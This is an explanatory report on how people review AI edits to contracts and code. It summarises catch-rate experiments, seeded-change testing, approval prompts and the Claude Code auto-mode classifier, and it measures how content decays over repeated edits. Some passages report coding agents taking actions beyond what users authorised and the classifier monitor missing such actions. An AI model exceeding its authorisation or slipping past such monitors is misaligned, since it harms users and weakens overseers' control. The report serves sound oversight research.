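People who negotiate contracts already use Word's *tracked changes* as a standard display. Word stores each insertion and deletion in the file, and a reader can accept or reject them one at a time. Anthropic's Claude for Word has a tracked changes mode that shows each edit in Word's own review pane, with the original text as a deletion and the new text as an insertion. Users can also restrict an edit to a selected passage. Anthropic advises them to review every tracked change before accepting it and not to send documents to a client or the other party without human review.

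Microsoft's undated support page *Edit with Copilot in Word* warns that Copilot edits the document directly and that Word tracks those edits only if the user has turned tracking on. According to the page, Copilot can't turn tracking on, and changing a paragraph may delete a comment attached to it. The exception is in shared documents, where Copilot must first show a preview for the user to confirm if it is drawing on the user's other files and emails.

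*Copilot in Word* (Hendrich, 2026) announces word-level tracked changes that users can turn on from Copilot, and support for adding and managing comments. Microsoft scheduled the general release for June and early July 2026. Since the support page still describes the older limits, users should check that tracking is on before they ask for an edit.

Hendrich also suggests asking Copilot to summarize all pending changes in a new section at the top of the document. This may be useful in a long negotiation, but the model-generated summary could omit something. It is also another edit, which someone has to delete before the parties sign.

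The precision of tracked changes depends on the tool that writes them. If a tool deletes the whole supplier clause and inserts a corrected copy, Word marks all 13 words, as a line diff would. An earlier version of Anthropic's *docx*, a set of instructions that Claude follows when it edits Word files, includes an instruction to mark only text that changes, because repeating unchanged text makes edits harder to review.

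Tracked changes are recorded during editing, whereas a diff is made afterwards by comparing two versions. If a tool changes a word without tracking it, that change won't appear in the review pane. The tool can test for this by rejecting every tracked change in a copy of the edited file and comparing the result with the saved original, including its formatting and comments. Any difference is an untracked change that the user would otherwise have had no chance to reject.

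## What people catch and miss when they review AI edits

A good display shows users every change, but they still have to work out which ones are wrong. Researchers measure how well people do this by planting errors or unrequested changes, called *seeded changes*. The *catch rate* is the share of seeded or known unwanted changes that reviewers reject or report. Few experiments have measured catch rates for AI edits to documents, and most of the rates they found are below half.

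### Showing edits inside the document

Laban and colleagues ran two experiments with InkSync. In the first, 55 people customized sales emails for a fictional travel agency, with about five minutes for each of three emails. They had to fix typos and informal phrases, and add recommendations to suit the customer and the destination. An outage at OpenAI spoiled three people's sessions, which left 52 to analyze. Each person used three of six interfaces, in random order. The table shows average results for four of the interfaces and the number of factual errors that the researchers found in the finished emails:

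| Interface | Typos and informal phrases left | Recommendations added | Factual errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 12.9 | 2.9 | 12 in 34 emails |
| Chat, user copies changes by hand | 12.8 | 4.3 | 11 in 29 emails |
| Chat, edits appear in the document | 11.6 | 5.5 | 20 in 30 emails |
| All of InkSync's editing tools | 5.2 | 4.9 | 11 in 35 emails |

People who had to copy changes from the chat by hand edited more slowly than everyone else, including those with no AI. Chat edits that appeared in the document removed that delay, but their gain in quality over hand-copied edits wasn't statistically significant, whether measured by errors left or recommendations added. The big drop in typos came from InkSync's automatic checkers, which look for typos and informal wording unprompted.

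Laban and colleagues measured speed as the edit distance from the original email divided by time. This measure suits a task that calls for large changes, but it would also make a tool that over-edits look fast.

The last column shows no evidence that marking each edit helped people keep errors out. Emails from the chat with edits in the document had almost twice as many errors as those from the chat without them. Most of the extra errors were minor, and those emails also had more recommendations that could be wrong. The researchers didn't report a significance test for this difference, and they probably missed some errors because they checked only the candidates that GPT-4 picked.

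### Warnings, searches and a second look

The second experiment, with 35 people, tested whether users could keep false information out. Participants could use only the chat, and its edits again appeared in the document. The researchers alternated between the normal prompt and one that told GPT-4 to add subtle factual errors, such as a claim that sushi was invented in New York. They chose Madagascar, Jordan and Malaysia as destinations because the participants, most of them in the United States, were unlikely to know them well.

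In the first task, people had no help with checking. In the second, they had InkSync's warnings about new information and its suggested web searches.

| Average per person | No warnings | Warnings and searches |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate edits suggested | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Inaccurate edits accepted | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Share of inaccurate edits kept out | 23.4% | 43.5% |
| Edits checked with the search tool | 0 | 2.1 |

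Without warnings, people kept out fewer than a quarter of the inaccurate edits, even though InkSync marked each edit and added it to the email only if they accepted it. The warnings and searches nearly doubled that share.

The paper's introduction states that verification led people to accept 44% fewer inaccurate edits, but the table shows that the number accepted fell from 2.3 to 1.7, or about 26%. The 44% is the share of inaccurate edits that people kept out when they had help.

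Some of the improvement may have come from practice. The researchers describe a random order for the first experiment but not for the second, and an appendix calls the two editing tasks "Step 1" and "Step 2". If everyone worked without help first, they had seen some false suggestions before the warnings appeared and may have become more suspicious.

Time was also short. In the second task, people received about six suggestions and checked two. Each check took 44 seconds on average, so checking them all would have taken roughly four and a half of their five minutes.

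In a third task, people spent five minutes auditing a finished email in which InkSync had highlighted all the text that came from the model. They only had to mark each highlighted passage as verified, incorrect or unsure. In emails that were edited with warnings and then audited, people kept out or detected 73% of the inaccurate edits. If 43.5% had been kept out during editing, the auditors found about half of the rest. The estimate of half is approximate because the researchers chose emails with at least five accepted edits for auditing.

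These were errors of fact, which people often can't detect without looking something up. A reader can notice a swap of "shall" for "will" without a search, so people could catch such changes at a quite different rate. About half the suggestions were false, far more than a user would normally see, and people who rarely see an error may check less carefully.

### Looking at a change without recognizing it

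*Change blindness* is the failure to notice a difference between two versions of a scene, even when it is in plain view. *Attention Capture Is Not Detection* (Deng, 2026) cites experiments by Rensink, O'Regan and Clark (1997), who alternated two photographs that differed in one region. A brief blank between the photographs hid the flicker that would normally draw the eye to the change, and viewers could take a long time to find even a large difference. Someone who reads a new draft after closing the old one has the same problem, because nothing on the page moves where a word has changed.

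The other failure is looking straight at something without recognizing it. In an experiment by Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013), 83% of radiologists searching lung scans for nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla that the researchers had inserted. Eye tracking showed that most of those who missed it had looked directly at it.

Deng tested both stages with AI edits to photographs. Fifty-nine people each viewed 60 pictures online and judged whether AI had modified them, while software estimated from their webcams where they were looking. Some pictures were untouched. In the others, a model had replaced one object with something that either fitted the scene or didn't. The object covered either 5–10% or 25–40% of the picture. In one bedroom, for example, the dog became a cat or a toaster, or the bed became a leather ottoman or a surfboard.

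People spent about 60% of their viewing time on the edited region when it was large and 16% when it was small, although small edits got more attention relative to their size. Plausibility had no detectable effect on where people looked, but an implausible object roughly doubled their odds of recognizing the edit. Size had only a slight effect on recognition, and that effect was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

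Across all the edited pictures, people looked at the edited region in 81% of trials but identified only about half of the pictures as edited.

Webcam tracking is imprecise, and Deng describes the sample as pilot-scale. The analysis also didn't account for some pictures being harder than others, which makes the results look more certain than they are. The main pattern is still believable because it matches decades of research on visual search.

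The viewers had no original to compare with and no diff, so only part of this applies to marked text. A diff helps a lot with the first stage, because a highlight draws attention to one changed word as easily as to ten, at least until the page has so many highlights that none stands out. The effect of size therefore matters mainly when people read a clean new draft or when the diff doesn't show a change.

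The effect of plausibility probably carries over to reviewing edits, though the reviewer's task is different. Deng's viewers had to decide whether someone had altered the picture, whereas a diff shows the change and the reviewer has to decide whether it is right. "The supplier will deliver the goods within 90 days" is an ordinary sentence, and highlighting "90" doesn't make it look wrong. The InkSync results fit this, since people accepted most of the plausible false edits that it marked. The Linux kernel patch fits too, since two experts overlooked a lost attribute that the diff showed.

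### Users who value control but don't check

People often say they feel in control of an AI editing tool even when they barely read its changes. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) compared TreeWriter, their editor for long documents, with Google Docs and its Gemini assistant. Twelve students used both to make six changes to a 4,000-word article and to write an 800-word essay. Before TreeWriter applied an AI edit, users had to confirm it in a dialog that showed the original text on the left and a diff on the right.

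For the article, the students rated their control over edits at 5.0 out of 7 with TreeWriter and 3.75 with Google Docs. One said the highlighted changes made comparing versions faster, and another asked while using Google Docs whether an external diff tool was allowed. But many said they often accepted TreeWriter's suggestions without looking closely. The researchers didn't plant any errors, so the study can't show how many bad edits got through.

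*Semantic Commit* (Vaithilingam, Kim and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring that. Twelve people each added new facts to two lists of 30 items, one describing a computer game and the other containing an AI assistant's notes about a user's finances. Each new fact contradicted some existing items, which also had to change. People used ChatGPT's Canvas editor for one list and the researchers' tool, SemanticCommit, for the other. SemanticCommit highlights items that may conflict, explains why, and requires the user to resolve each one.

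People strongly preferred SemanticCommit to Canvas for control. With SemanticCommit, they triggered an average of four edits per task one at a time, compared with 0.65 in Canvas. They took longer (5 minutes 41 seconds compared with 4 minutes 7 seconds) but didn't report a significantly higher workload.

Eight of the 12 participants said they didn't trust AI to make changes without checking them by hand. But in 18 cases Canvas failed to find any conflicts, and in nine of those the user accepted the result without checking further. Similarly, five SemanticCommit users skipped parts of the list that the tool hadn't highlighted.

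When a tool flags some kinds of change and not others, users may assume that unflagged changes are safe. For example, flagging numbers and modal verbs in a contract editor can help users catch more bad changes to those but lead them to miss more of the others. A test that seeds only flagged kinds of change would then make the display look better than it is.

### Editing a draft that is mostly right

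Errors are also easy to miss when the text around them is good. In *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?*, Do, Mirani and colleagues (2026) studied 30 people who were new to audio description, the spoken narration that tells blind viewers what is happening in a video. They described five videos of about two minutes each. They wrote one description from scratch, edited rough AI drafts for two videos, and edited better drafts, which a model had written with professional guidelines, for the other two.

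With the better drafts, people finished in about 14 minutes on average, compared with 31 for the rough drafts, and kept 93% of the AI's contribution, by a measure that combines wording and timing. But some of what they kept was wrong. In a video on folding paper, the better draft gave a turn as 45 degrees when the video showed 90. Only one of 13 people corrected it. In a lesson on nerve cells, the draft gave the wrong location for a circle on a diagram, and two of 15 people revised that description.

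People did correct another mistake in the paper-folding draft, which described a horizontal fold as diagonal. A wrong fold is probably easier to spot than a wrong angle. Do and colleagues found these errors by examining the finished descriptions, so these examples don't give an overall catch rate.

Both AI drafts for a cooking video left out the on-screen instruction to add half a teaspoon of baking powder, which provided an accidental test of whether reviewers catch omissions.

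| Starting point | People who included the baking powder |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 14 of 16 |
| Better draft | 5 of 8 |
| Rough draft | 1 of 6 |

Almost everyone who started from nothing included the instruction, so the need for it wasn't hard to see. Those who started from the rough draft had many other problems to fix, which may have left them less attention for what was missing. The groups are very small, but the result suggests that a reviewer busy rejecting trivial over-edits could also miss something important that the tool failed to do.

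The draft's wording also influenced what people added. One participant noticed that a rough draft of a scene from the film *Tangled* left out a character hiding, and added a sentence about it. The new sentence called her "the woman", as the draft did, instead of Rapunzel. Similarly, someone editing a contract could write "will" in a new sentence because the tool had already changed "shall" to "will" in the sentence before.

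### Experts who were told to verify

Expertise and a clear warning don't solve the problem either. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) had 12 people with teaching experience score 12 instructional videos from 1 to 5 on ten criteria. These experts first gave their own scores, then saw an AI system's score and reasons for each criterion, rated how far they agreed, and could revise their own score. Their instructions included a warning that the assistant could be wrong and the advice to "verify, don't copy".

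The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points without the experts' knowledge. The experts disagreed with the false scores 44% of the time and with correct scores 10% of the time. They caught 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. They also caught undeserved praise more often (51%) than undeserved criticism (40%).

The experts were reviewing AI scores rather than edits, and teaching quality is partly a matter of opinion. Before they saw the AI's scores, their own agreed only moderately with one another. But they had just watched the videos and recorded their judgments, which should have made a false score easier to detect than a false edit to a document the reviewer last read a month ago.

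The experts rarely revised their own scores, changing 21% after seeing a false AI score and 17% after seeing a correct one. Keeping the original score is often the right response to a false one, and only 17% of the revisions after a false score moved towards it, so most of the false scores the experts failed to catch did no harm. Users of an editing tool don't have this protection, because any edit they accept goes into the document, whether or not they had formed an opinion about it.

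### Seeding changes in one's own tool

None of these catch rates applies directly to a contract editor or a coding assistant. A developer can measure the rate for their own tool by running it on sample documents, planting changes in some of its edits, and asking people similar to the intended users to review them. The test should use copies so that no planted change can reach a real contract.

The seeded changes should be of several kinds, because a display can help with one and do nothing for another. For a request to correct the spelling in a supply contract, they might include these:

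| Seeded change | Example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Number | "30 days" becomes "90 days" | Whether people read small changes |
| Plausible word swap | "shall" becomes "will" | Whether they recognize an unrequested change that reads well |
| Deletion | The repair clause disappears | Whether they read what the tool removed |
| Change inside a move | The repair clause moves, and "free of charge" becomes "at a fair price" | Whether the display reveals altered words in moved text |
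| New fact | The tool adds a wrong address for the supplier | Whether they check information outside the document |
| Missed correction | "recieving" stays in one clause | Whether they read unmarked text |

Someone should first confirm that a careful reviewer could detect each planted error with the materials available. Dong and colleagues discarded eight of their 34 planted errors because either the experts had no clear consensus or detecting the error required knowledge that the video didn't supply.

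Seeding many errors gives more data per reviewer but teaches reviewers to expect errors. *From Use to Oversight* (2026), for example, describes a writing assistant that the researchers modified to put a spelling or grammar error in two of every five suggestions. One or two seeded errors among 40 good changes would be closer to normal use, but the developer would need more reviewers.

A study of how people review AI edits should also present the edits as real tools do. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) asked students to choose which of eight AI writing suggestions to apply. It showed all eight at once, rather than one at a time, because commercial chatbots present feedback that way.

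Some test documents should contain only good edits, so that the developer can count false alarms, where a reviewer rejects a good edit. A reviewer who rejects everything catches every bad edit but gets no use from the tool. Suppose a contract has 38 good edits and two bad ones. With one display, people catch 60% of the bad edits and reject 30% of the good ones. With another, they catch 55% and reject 5%. On average, people catch 1.2 bad edits per contract with the first display and 1.1 with the second, but they lose about 11 good edits with the first and only about two with the second, so most people would choose the second.

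To compare two displays, a developer can have each reviewer use both, on different documents. Half the reviewers should start with one display and half with the other, and every document should appear equally often in both, so that neither practice nor an easy document favors one display. The developer should record how long each review takes. Asking reviewers afterwards which changes they doubted also helps, because the EduPanel experts often noticed an error without acting on it.

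### How many reviews the test needs

A *trial* is one reviewer facing one seeded change. If the true catch rate is p and the developer wants an estimate within a margin d, with 95% confidence, the number of independent trials is roughly:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

For a catch rate of 40% and a margin of 10 percentage points, that gives 3.84 × 0.4 × 0.6 / 0.01, or about 92 trials. Halving the margin to five points would take four times as many. Estimating the catch rate separately for each of the six kinds of change in the table, with a 10-point margin, would take about 92 trials per kind, or roughly 550 in all.

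Ninety-two trials are independent only if they come from 92 people. When each person contributes several, the results overlap, because a careful reviewer tends to catch most of the seeded changes and a hurried one tends to miss most of them. If each person reviews m seeded changes and r is the correlation between one person's results, the number of trials has to grow by this factor:

1 + (m − 1) × r

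With eight changes per person and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.7, so the test needs about 157 trials from 20 people. With a correlation of 0.3, it needs about 286 trials from 36 people. The developer can estimate the correlation from a small pilot.

The seeded changes need to vary for the same reason. If every reviewer sees the same altered number, the test measures how noticeable that number is and gives little evidence about altered numbers in general.

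The formula also gives a rough margin of error for the InkSync results. In the task without warnings, its 35 users received about 105 inaccurate edits and kept out 23.4% of them. The margin of error on that figure would be about eight percentage points if the edits were independent, but it is probably wider because each person received about three.

Comparing the catch rates of two displays takes more trials than estimating the rate for one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 60%, a developer needs about 95 independent trials with each display. Detecting a rise from 40% to 50% takes about 385 with each. A small team should therefore start by comparing displays that it expects to differ a lot, such as a plain line diff and a word diff that flags changed numbers, and choose between two shades of highlighting by preference.

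## Deciding how much checking to ask of users

A developer who knows how often users catch bad changes still has to decide which changes to ask them to approve. Each request adds to the *verification burden*, the time and attention users spend checking a tool's changes. People stop reading the requests when there are too many, but with too few, unwanted changes go into the document before anyone can stop them.

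### What people say they check and what they approve

The SemanticCommit study found that people tend to check less than they say they would, so designers can't rely only on users' answers when deciding how much checking to ask for.

In manual mode, Claude Code asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports from usage records that users approved 97% of these prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off, and 62% of users had at some point switched them off or told the program to stop asking about shell commands. About half of command-line users had also written rules that approve some commands in advance, and many of these rules were broad enough to let the model run any script it writes.

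A 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users approve commands without reading the prompts. If 2% of commands were ones the user wouldn't want, a perfect reviewer would approve 98% of commands, and someone who never reads would approve 100%. Anthropic thinks most of the prompts were for safe, routine commands.

Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people look at plans more closely, and it may well be right, but plans also give people more to disagree with. A command that runs the tests leaves little to dispute, while a plan for reorganizing a program has alternatives, and users may reject it just to ask for a revision. To find out whether people read what they approve, a test would have to deliberately include something they ought to refuse.

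### A dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers, recruited by a research vendor, who knew only that they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. Anthropic also tested the commands on *auto mode*, in which a language model classifies each action as one to block or allow. Auto mode blocked 89% of them.

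Anthropic's counts imply this breakdown:

| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The right-hand column matters most to anyone considering both checks. Testers refused six of the 116 commands the classifier allowed, or about 5%. Adding a human prompt after the classifier would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943.

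Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Anthropic doesn't say how many testers were in each group, or whether it chose the position of the planted prompt at random. If the position wasn't random, some of the drop could come from differences between the testers who got that far and those who didn't.

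Each tester saw only one planted command, so the results are independent and the margin of error on the 13.6% is about two percentage points. The figure may not apply to other settings, however. The testers judged shell commands, which takes different knowledge from judging text edits. They also worked in a test environment, where losing a file would not have mattered to them, and some may have approved the command for that reason. A developer working on their own company's database would presumably be more careful, though nobody has measured by how much.

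Anthropic was also testing its own product, and a catch rate means little without a false alarm rate. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier Anthropic post, reports a false alarm rate of 0.4% on 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees. The classifier also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the model had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorized by the user. For example, "Clean up the PR" doesn't authorize overwriting a shared branch's history. An editing tool makes much the same mistake when it treats "fix this paragraph" as permission to rewrite it.

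In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about Anthropic's results, Willison (2026) agrees that asking people to approve every few steps doesn't keep them safe. But he points out that auto mode still missed 11% of the commands. He asks for more independent confirmation and prefers to limit what an agent can reach.

Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans in August 2026, and according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan by November. Cursor, a rival coding tool, reports that its similar mode interrupts the user in only about 7% of chats.

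None of this protects the wording of a contract. As Anthropic describes auto mode, edits to files inside the project folder skip the classifier because the user can review them later through version control. If the model changes "shall" to "will" in a contract in that folder, the user gets no prompt and the classifier doesn't check the edit.

### How the size of a change affects its review

Tools can reduce the burden on users by asking them to check less often or by making each change smaller. In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli had 50 developers, nearly all professionals, review three changes to a text editor, each containing defects the researchers had added.

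| | Small change | Larger change B | Larger change A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines shown | 31 | 233 | 490 |
| Defects found | 1.8 of 3 | 3.5 of 10 | 3.2 of 9 |
| Average review time | 8.5 min | 26.9 min | 23.9 min |
| Time per line | 16 s | 7 s | 3 s |

Reviewers found 59% of the defects in the small change and 35% in the larger ones. They spent about three times as long on a larger change, but it had 8 to 16 times as many lines, so they spent much less time on each line. Some of those lines needed less time because change A, one of the larger ones, was largely moved code.

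Some defects were harder to find than others, so Baum and colleagues also compared how often reviewers found one type that appeared in both the small change and change A, a function call with two arguments in the wrong order. Reviewers found it 76% of the time in the small change, but those who reviewed change A as their first large change found one such defect there only 36% of the time. Reviewers always saw the small change first, when they were fresh, but the gap was about as wide for the first large review as for the second, so tiredness probably isn't the main explanation.

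Reviewers' attention declines similarly in real projects. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) analyzed 330,343 pull requests that each changed at least two files. Each additional file lowered the odds that any given file received a comment by about 8.7%, which compounds to a drop of about 60% over ten additional files.

Their data on missed bugs are harder to interpret. The share of files whose next change was a bug fix was above 60% for pull requests with two or three files, 35% for those with ten, and above 59% for those with more than 20. But the association with size was weak overall, and a later fix may address a bug that predates the pull request, so these figures are not a good reason to make small changes larger.

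Splitting up a large change may not help people catch more defects, since it didn't in di Biase and colleagues' experiment. A minimal edit, unlike splitting, reduces the number of lines to review. If a tool inserts 60 lines where one would do, dividing them among six reviews still leaves 60 lines to read.

### What happened when output doubled

Even small changes can overwhelm reviewers if there are enough of them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had told them to double their output with AI. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21 to 44 a month. The researchers tie an increase of about 1.5 times to developers' own use of AI. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at the same time, and may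 or may not have come from AI.

The company had more developers writing code by then, so total volume tripled, but the number of reviewers rose by only half. Each reviewer's load therefore doubled, and the company turned to automated review:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

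Humans kept approving about half of all pull requests without a comment. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61.

The share of pull requests that reverted earlier work didn't rise, and may have fallen slightly. Much of the lost human review may not have been catching serious problems, or the automated reviewers may have caught them instead. But developers usually revert a change only after someone notices a problem, so the share doesn't reflect a lost safeguard or a clumsy rewrite that nobody has noticed yet. He and colleagues don't rule out such problems. The total number of pull requests also grew, so a steady share still meant more reverts, about 40% more per developer.

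People are also reviewing less in open-source projects, though AI may not be the only cause. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of the merged pull requests that people wrote with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that human comments per thousand lines had fallen by about half since early 2024, both for pull requests with traceable AI use and for those without. Reviewers were less likely to look at the ones with traceable AI use, by a median of eight percentage points, but that gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, so a few very prolific people may account for it.

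### When a check is worth its cost

People skip checks partly because checking takes effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested this in five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. On easy mazes, people accepted its wrong answers as often with an explanation as without one. On harder mazes, where an explanation saved more effort, people who were given one accepted fewer wrong answers. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when explanations were easier to check and when they were paid more for getting the answer right.

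These effects will probably have the same direction in contract editing but not the same size, because a maze has one correct exit and a contract edit is rarely so clear-cut. If a tool requires a laborious check on something the user doesn't care about, the user will click "accept" without checking. The developer should therefore work out beforehand whether the check is worth making.

A simple rule is to ask for a check when

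p × r × L > c

Here p is the chance that the change is unwanted, r is the chance that checking catches an unwanted change, L is the loss if one gets through, and c is the time or money the check takes. The left side is the average loss that the check prevents. L and c have to be in the same unit, such as minutes or dollars.

Suppose 2% of a tool's changes are unwanted and a check catches half of them. Let c, the time a check takes, be 44 seconds, the average for a fact check in InkSync. The check is then worthwhile if missing an unwanted change would lose more than 44 / (0.02 × 0.5) = 4,400 seconds, or about 73 minutes. A wrong restaurant recommendation in a friendly email wouldn't justify the check, but a wrong delivery deadline in a contract easily would.

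The threshold is very sensitive to the other values. All the figures for p and r below are assumptions, and so is the three seconds:

| Check | p | r | c | Pays if the loss exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up a fact | 2% | 50% | 44 s | 73 min |
| The same, by someone who has nearly stopped paying attention | 2% | 5% | 44 s | 12 h |
| The same, after automatic checks remove three-quarters of unwanted changes | 0.5% | 50% | 44 s | 5 h |
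| Reading one changed word in a word diff | 2% | 50% | 3 s | 5 min |

As the last row shows, checking is worthwhile for many more edits if it takes three seconds instead of 44, which is why the display matters so much. The second row shows how excessive prompting can do harm. The rule treats each check separately, but if people stop reading after 50 prompts, every unnecessary prompt also lowers r for the ones that matter. A developer should include that effect in c, along with the good edits that reviewers reject by mistake.

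Developers can estimate r by seeding changes and c by timing reviews. Counting the changes that users reject or undo gives a minimum for p, because it misses unwanted changes that nobody noticed. L is the hardest to estimate, and it often falls on someone other than the person checking. A contractor who skips a review saves a few minutes, but the company that signs the contract may lose thousands. Users' behavior will then reflect a much smaller L than the company's, so the company may have to decide which checks to require.

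Averages are also a poor guide to rare disasters. If an edit could make someone lose their house, skipping the check isn't sensible even when p is tiny, and a fixed requirement to check is safer than a formula that relies on a guessed probability.

### Choosing between undo, batches, prompts and plans

The rule leads to different treatment for different edits. The table is a design suggestion that no experiment has tested as a whole.

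| Edit | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Spelling correction in the user's own rough draft | Apply at once, with undo |
| Dozens of spelling corrections in a contract | Collect them for one review |
| Changed number, swapped modal verb or unrequested deletion in a contract | Stop for a decision on each |
| Rewriting a report or reorganizing code across many files | Ask for approval of a plan, then show the diff |
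| Sending the document, or overwriting the only copy | Stop, because undo won't help |

Undo requires the least effort from users, but it limits the harm only if somebody notices the mistake. A writer rereading an email will probably see that the tool has made a sentence too formal. In a contract, nobody may notice that the tool has replaced "shall" with "will" until the parties disagree, and by then undo is useless. Undo works well for edits that the user will read anyway before they have any effect.

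Batching saves time because each review has a fixed overhead, however many edits it covers. *DeputyDev* (2025), a study of an AI code review assistant by the team that built it, identifies switching from other work as the largest part of that overhead. If a lawyer needs 60 seconds to get back into a contract and five seconds to judge each spelling correction, ten separate reviews take almost 11 minutes, while one batch of ten takes less than two. These times are invented, but the saving is large whenever judging an edit takes less time than switching to it.

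Batches should have a size limit, because Baum and colleagues' reviewers found much less in the larger changes. Each batch should also contain only one kind of edit.

It makes sense for a tool to ask the user to approve a plan when the edit is large and the request has more than one reasonable meaning. Suppose a user asks the tool to put a contract into plainer English, and it proposes to replace "shall" with "must" in 41 places, split the long sentences and leave the defined terms alone. A user who wants to keep "shall" can strike out that item in a few seconds. Without the plan, they would have to find and reject 41 changes.

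The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that asking users to approve a plan is often worthwhile. If a plan takes a minute to read, and each rejection saves the user from an approach they didn't want, then asking saves time on average when the wrong approach would waste more than 60 / 0.39 seconds, or about two and a half minutes. Both conditions are assumptions, and users would probably reject fewer plans from a tool for short letters than from a coding agent. Users still need to check the diff, because the model may not follow the plan. The approved plan can set the edit scope, so that software rejects changes outside it.

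Some approval prompts should depend on what has already happened. Claude Code goes back to manual approval if its classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. An editing tool could do the same when its automatic checks keep rejecting the model's edits, since that usually means the model has misunderstood the request or the limits are wrong.

### Fewer prompts and less control

One reason to use fewer prompts is that a prompt people approve without reading protects nobody. It can make matters worse if the record then shows that a person approved the change. Prompts also stop the work until somebody answers. Anthropic reports that among its Team and Enterprise customers, people who use auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests, although the people who chose it may already have been more productive.

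Anthropic also looked at sessions flagged by its safety system. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison has the same weakness, because users chose their own mode and probably used each for different work. Another limitation is that a language model graded the harm.

Besides catching errors, however, an approval prompt shows users what the tool is doing and lets them ask for something else, even when nothing is wrong. A classifier that can block dangerous commands can't detect that an author likes long sentences. People also have to answer for documents they sign, and a lawyer who lets a tool word a clause and never reads it will struggle to explain it to a client.

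Experienced users seem to approve fewer steps in advance but interrupt more often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. That share rose to over 40% after about 750 sessions, while the share of turns in which users interrupted the model rose from 5% to 9%. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* presents this as a shift from approving each step to stepping in when something looks unusual.

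Relying on users to interrupt can work for an agent that runs for 40 minutes and shows its progress, but not for a tool that makes 40 changes to a contract in three seconds. Users of such a tool need a complete diff afterwards and a way to reverse each change separately. They should also be able to choose which kinds of edit always require their approval, since a novelist and a tax lawyer will want to approve quite different ones.

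For documents that people sign or send, a reasonable compromise is to let the tool make low-risk edits without asking but require the user to review the changes once before signing or sending. The diff for that review should start from the last version the user read, so that it includes every edit the tool has made since then.

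## Keeping a document intact over many edits

A contract may go through dozens of AI edits before the final review, and a tool that looks safe on one edit can do serious damage over 20. If each edit preserves 99% of the content and the losses are independent, about 82% (0.99²⁰) is left after 20 edits.

Real losses may follow a different pattern. Suppose instead that 95% of edits lose nothing and the other 5% each destroy a fifth of what remains. The average loss per edit is still 1%, but the damage falls very unevenly:

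| After 20 edits | Every edit loses 1% | One edit in 20 loses 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Average content left | 82% | 82% |
| Documents with no loss | None | 36% |
| Documents with 64% or less left | None | 26% |

In the second case, a developer who tested a single edit would find nothing wrong 95% of the time. Losses may not be independent. If one edit deletes the repair clause and the user later asks to extend the repair period, the model has nothing to change and may invent a clause.

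### Twenty edits in 52 fields

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured these losses with DELEGATE-52, a benchmark released in April 2026. It has 310 sets of real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography, music notation, recipes and Python. Laban also led the InkSync study.

Writing correct answers for so many kinds of edit would take a lot of work, so the researchers used pairs of instructions in which the second should undo the first. For example, a model splits a non-profit's ledger into one file per expense category, then merges the files back into a single ledger in date order. A perfect model would return the original. Each instruction starts a new session, in which the model sees the current files but not the original or the earlier steps. Ten round trips make 20 interactions.

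For each field, the researchers wrote software that parses the document and compares its content with the original. Ingredients make up 40% of a recipe's score, steps 40% and tips 20%. Changing "200 g" of butter to "0.2 kg" doesn't affect the score, but changing it to "800 g" lowers it. General measures of similarity were a poor substitute. Even GPT-5.4's ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.47 with the parsed scores when the two versions were about the same length.

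The researchers tested 19 models. The table shows six of them, with the share of runs in which at least one round trip cost 10 points or more:

| Model | Score after 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a large failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 55% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% | 61% |
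| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% | 96% |

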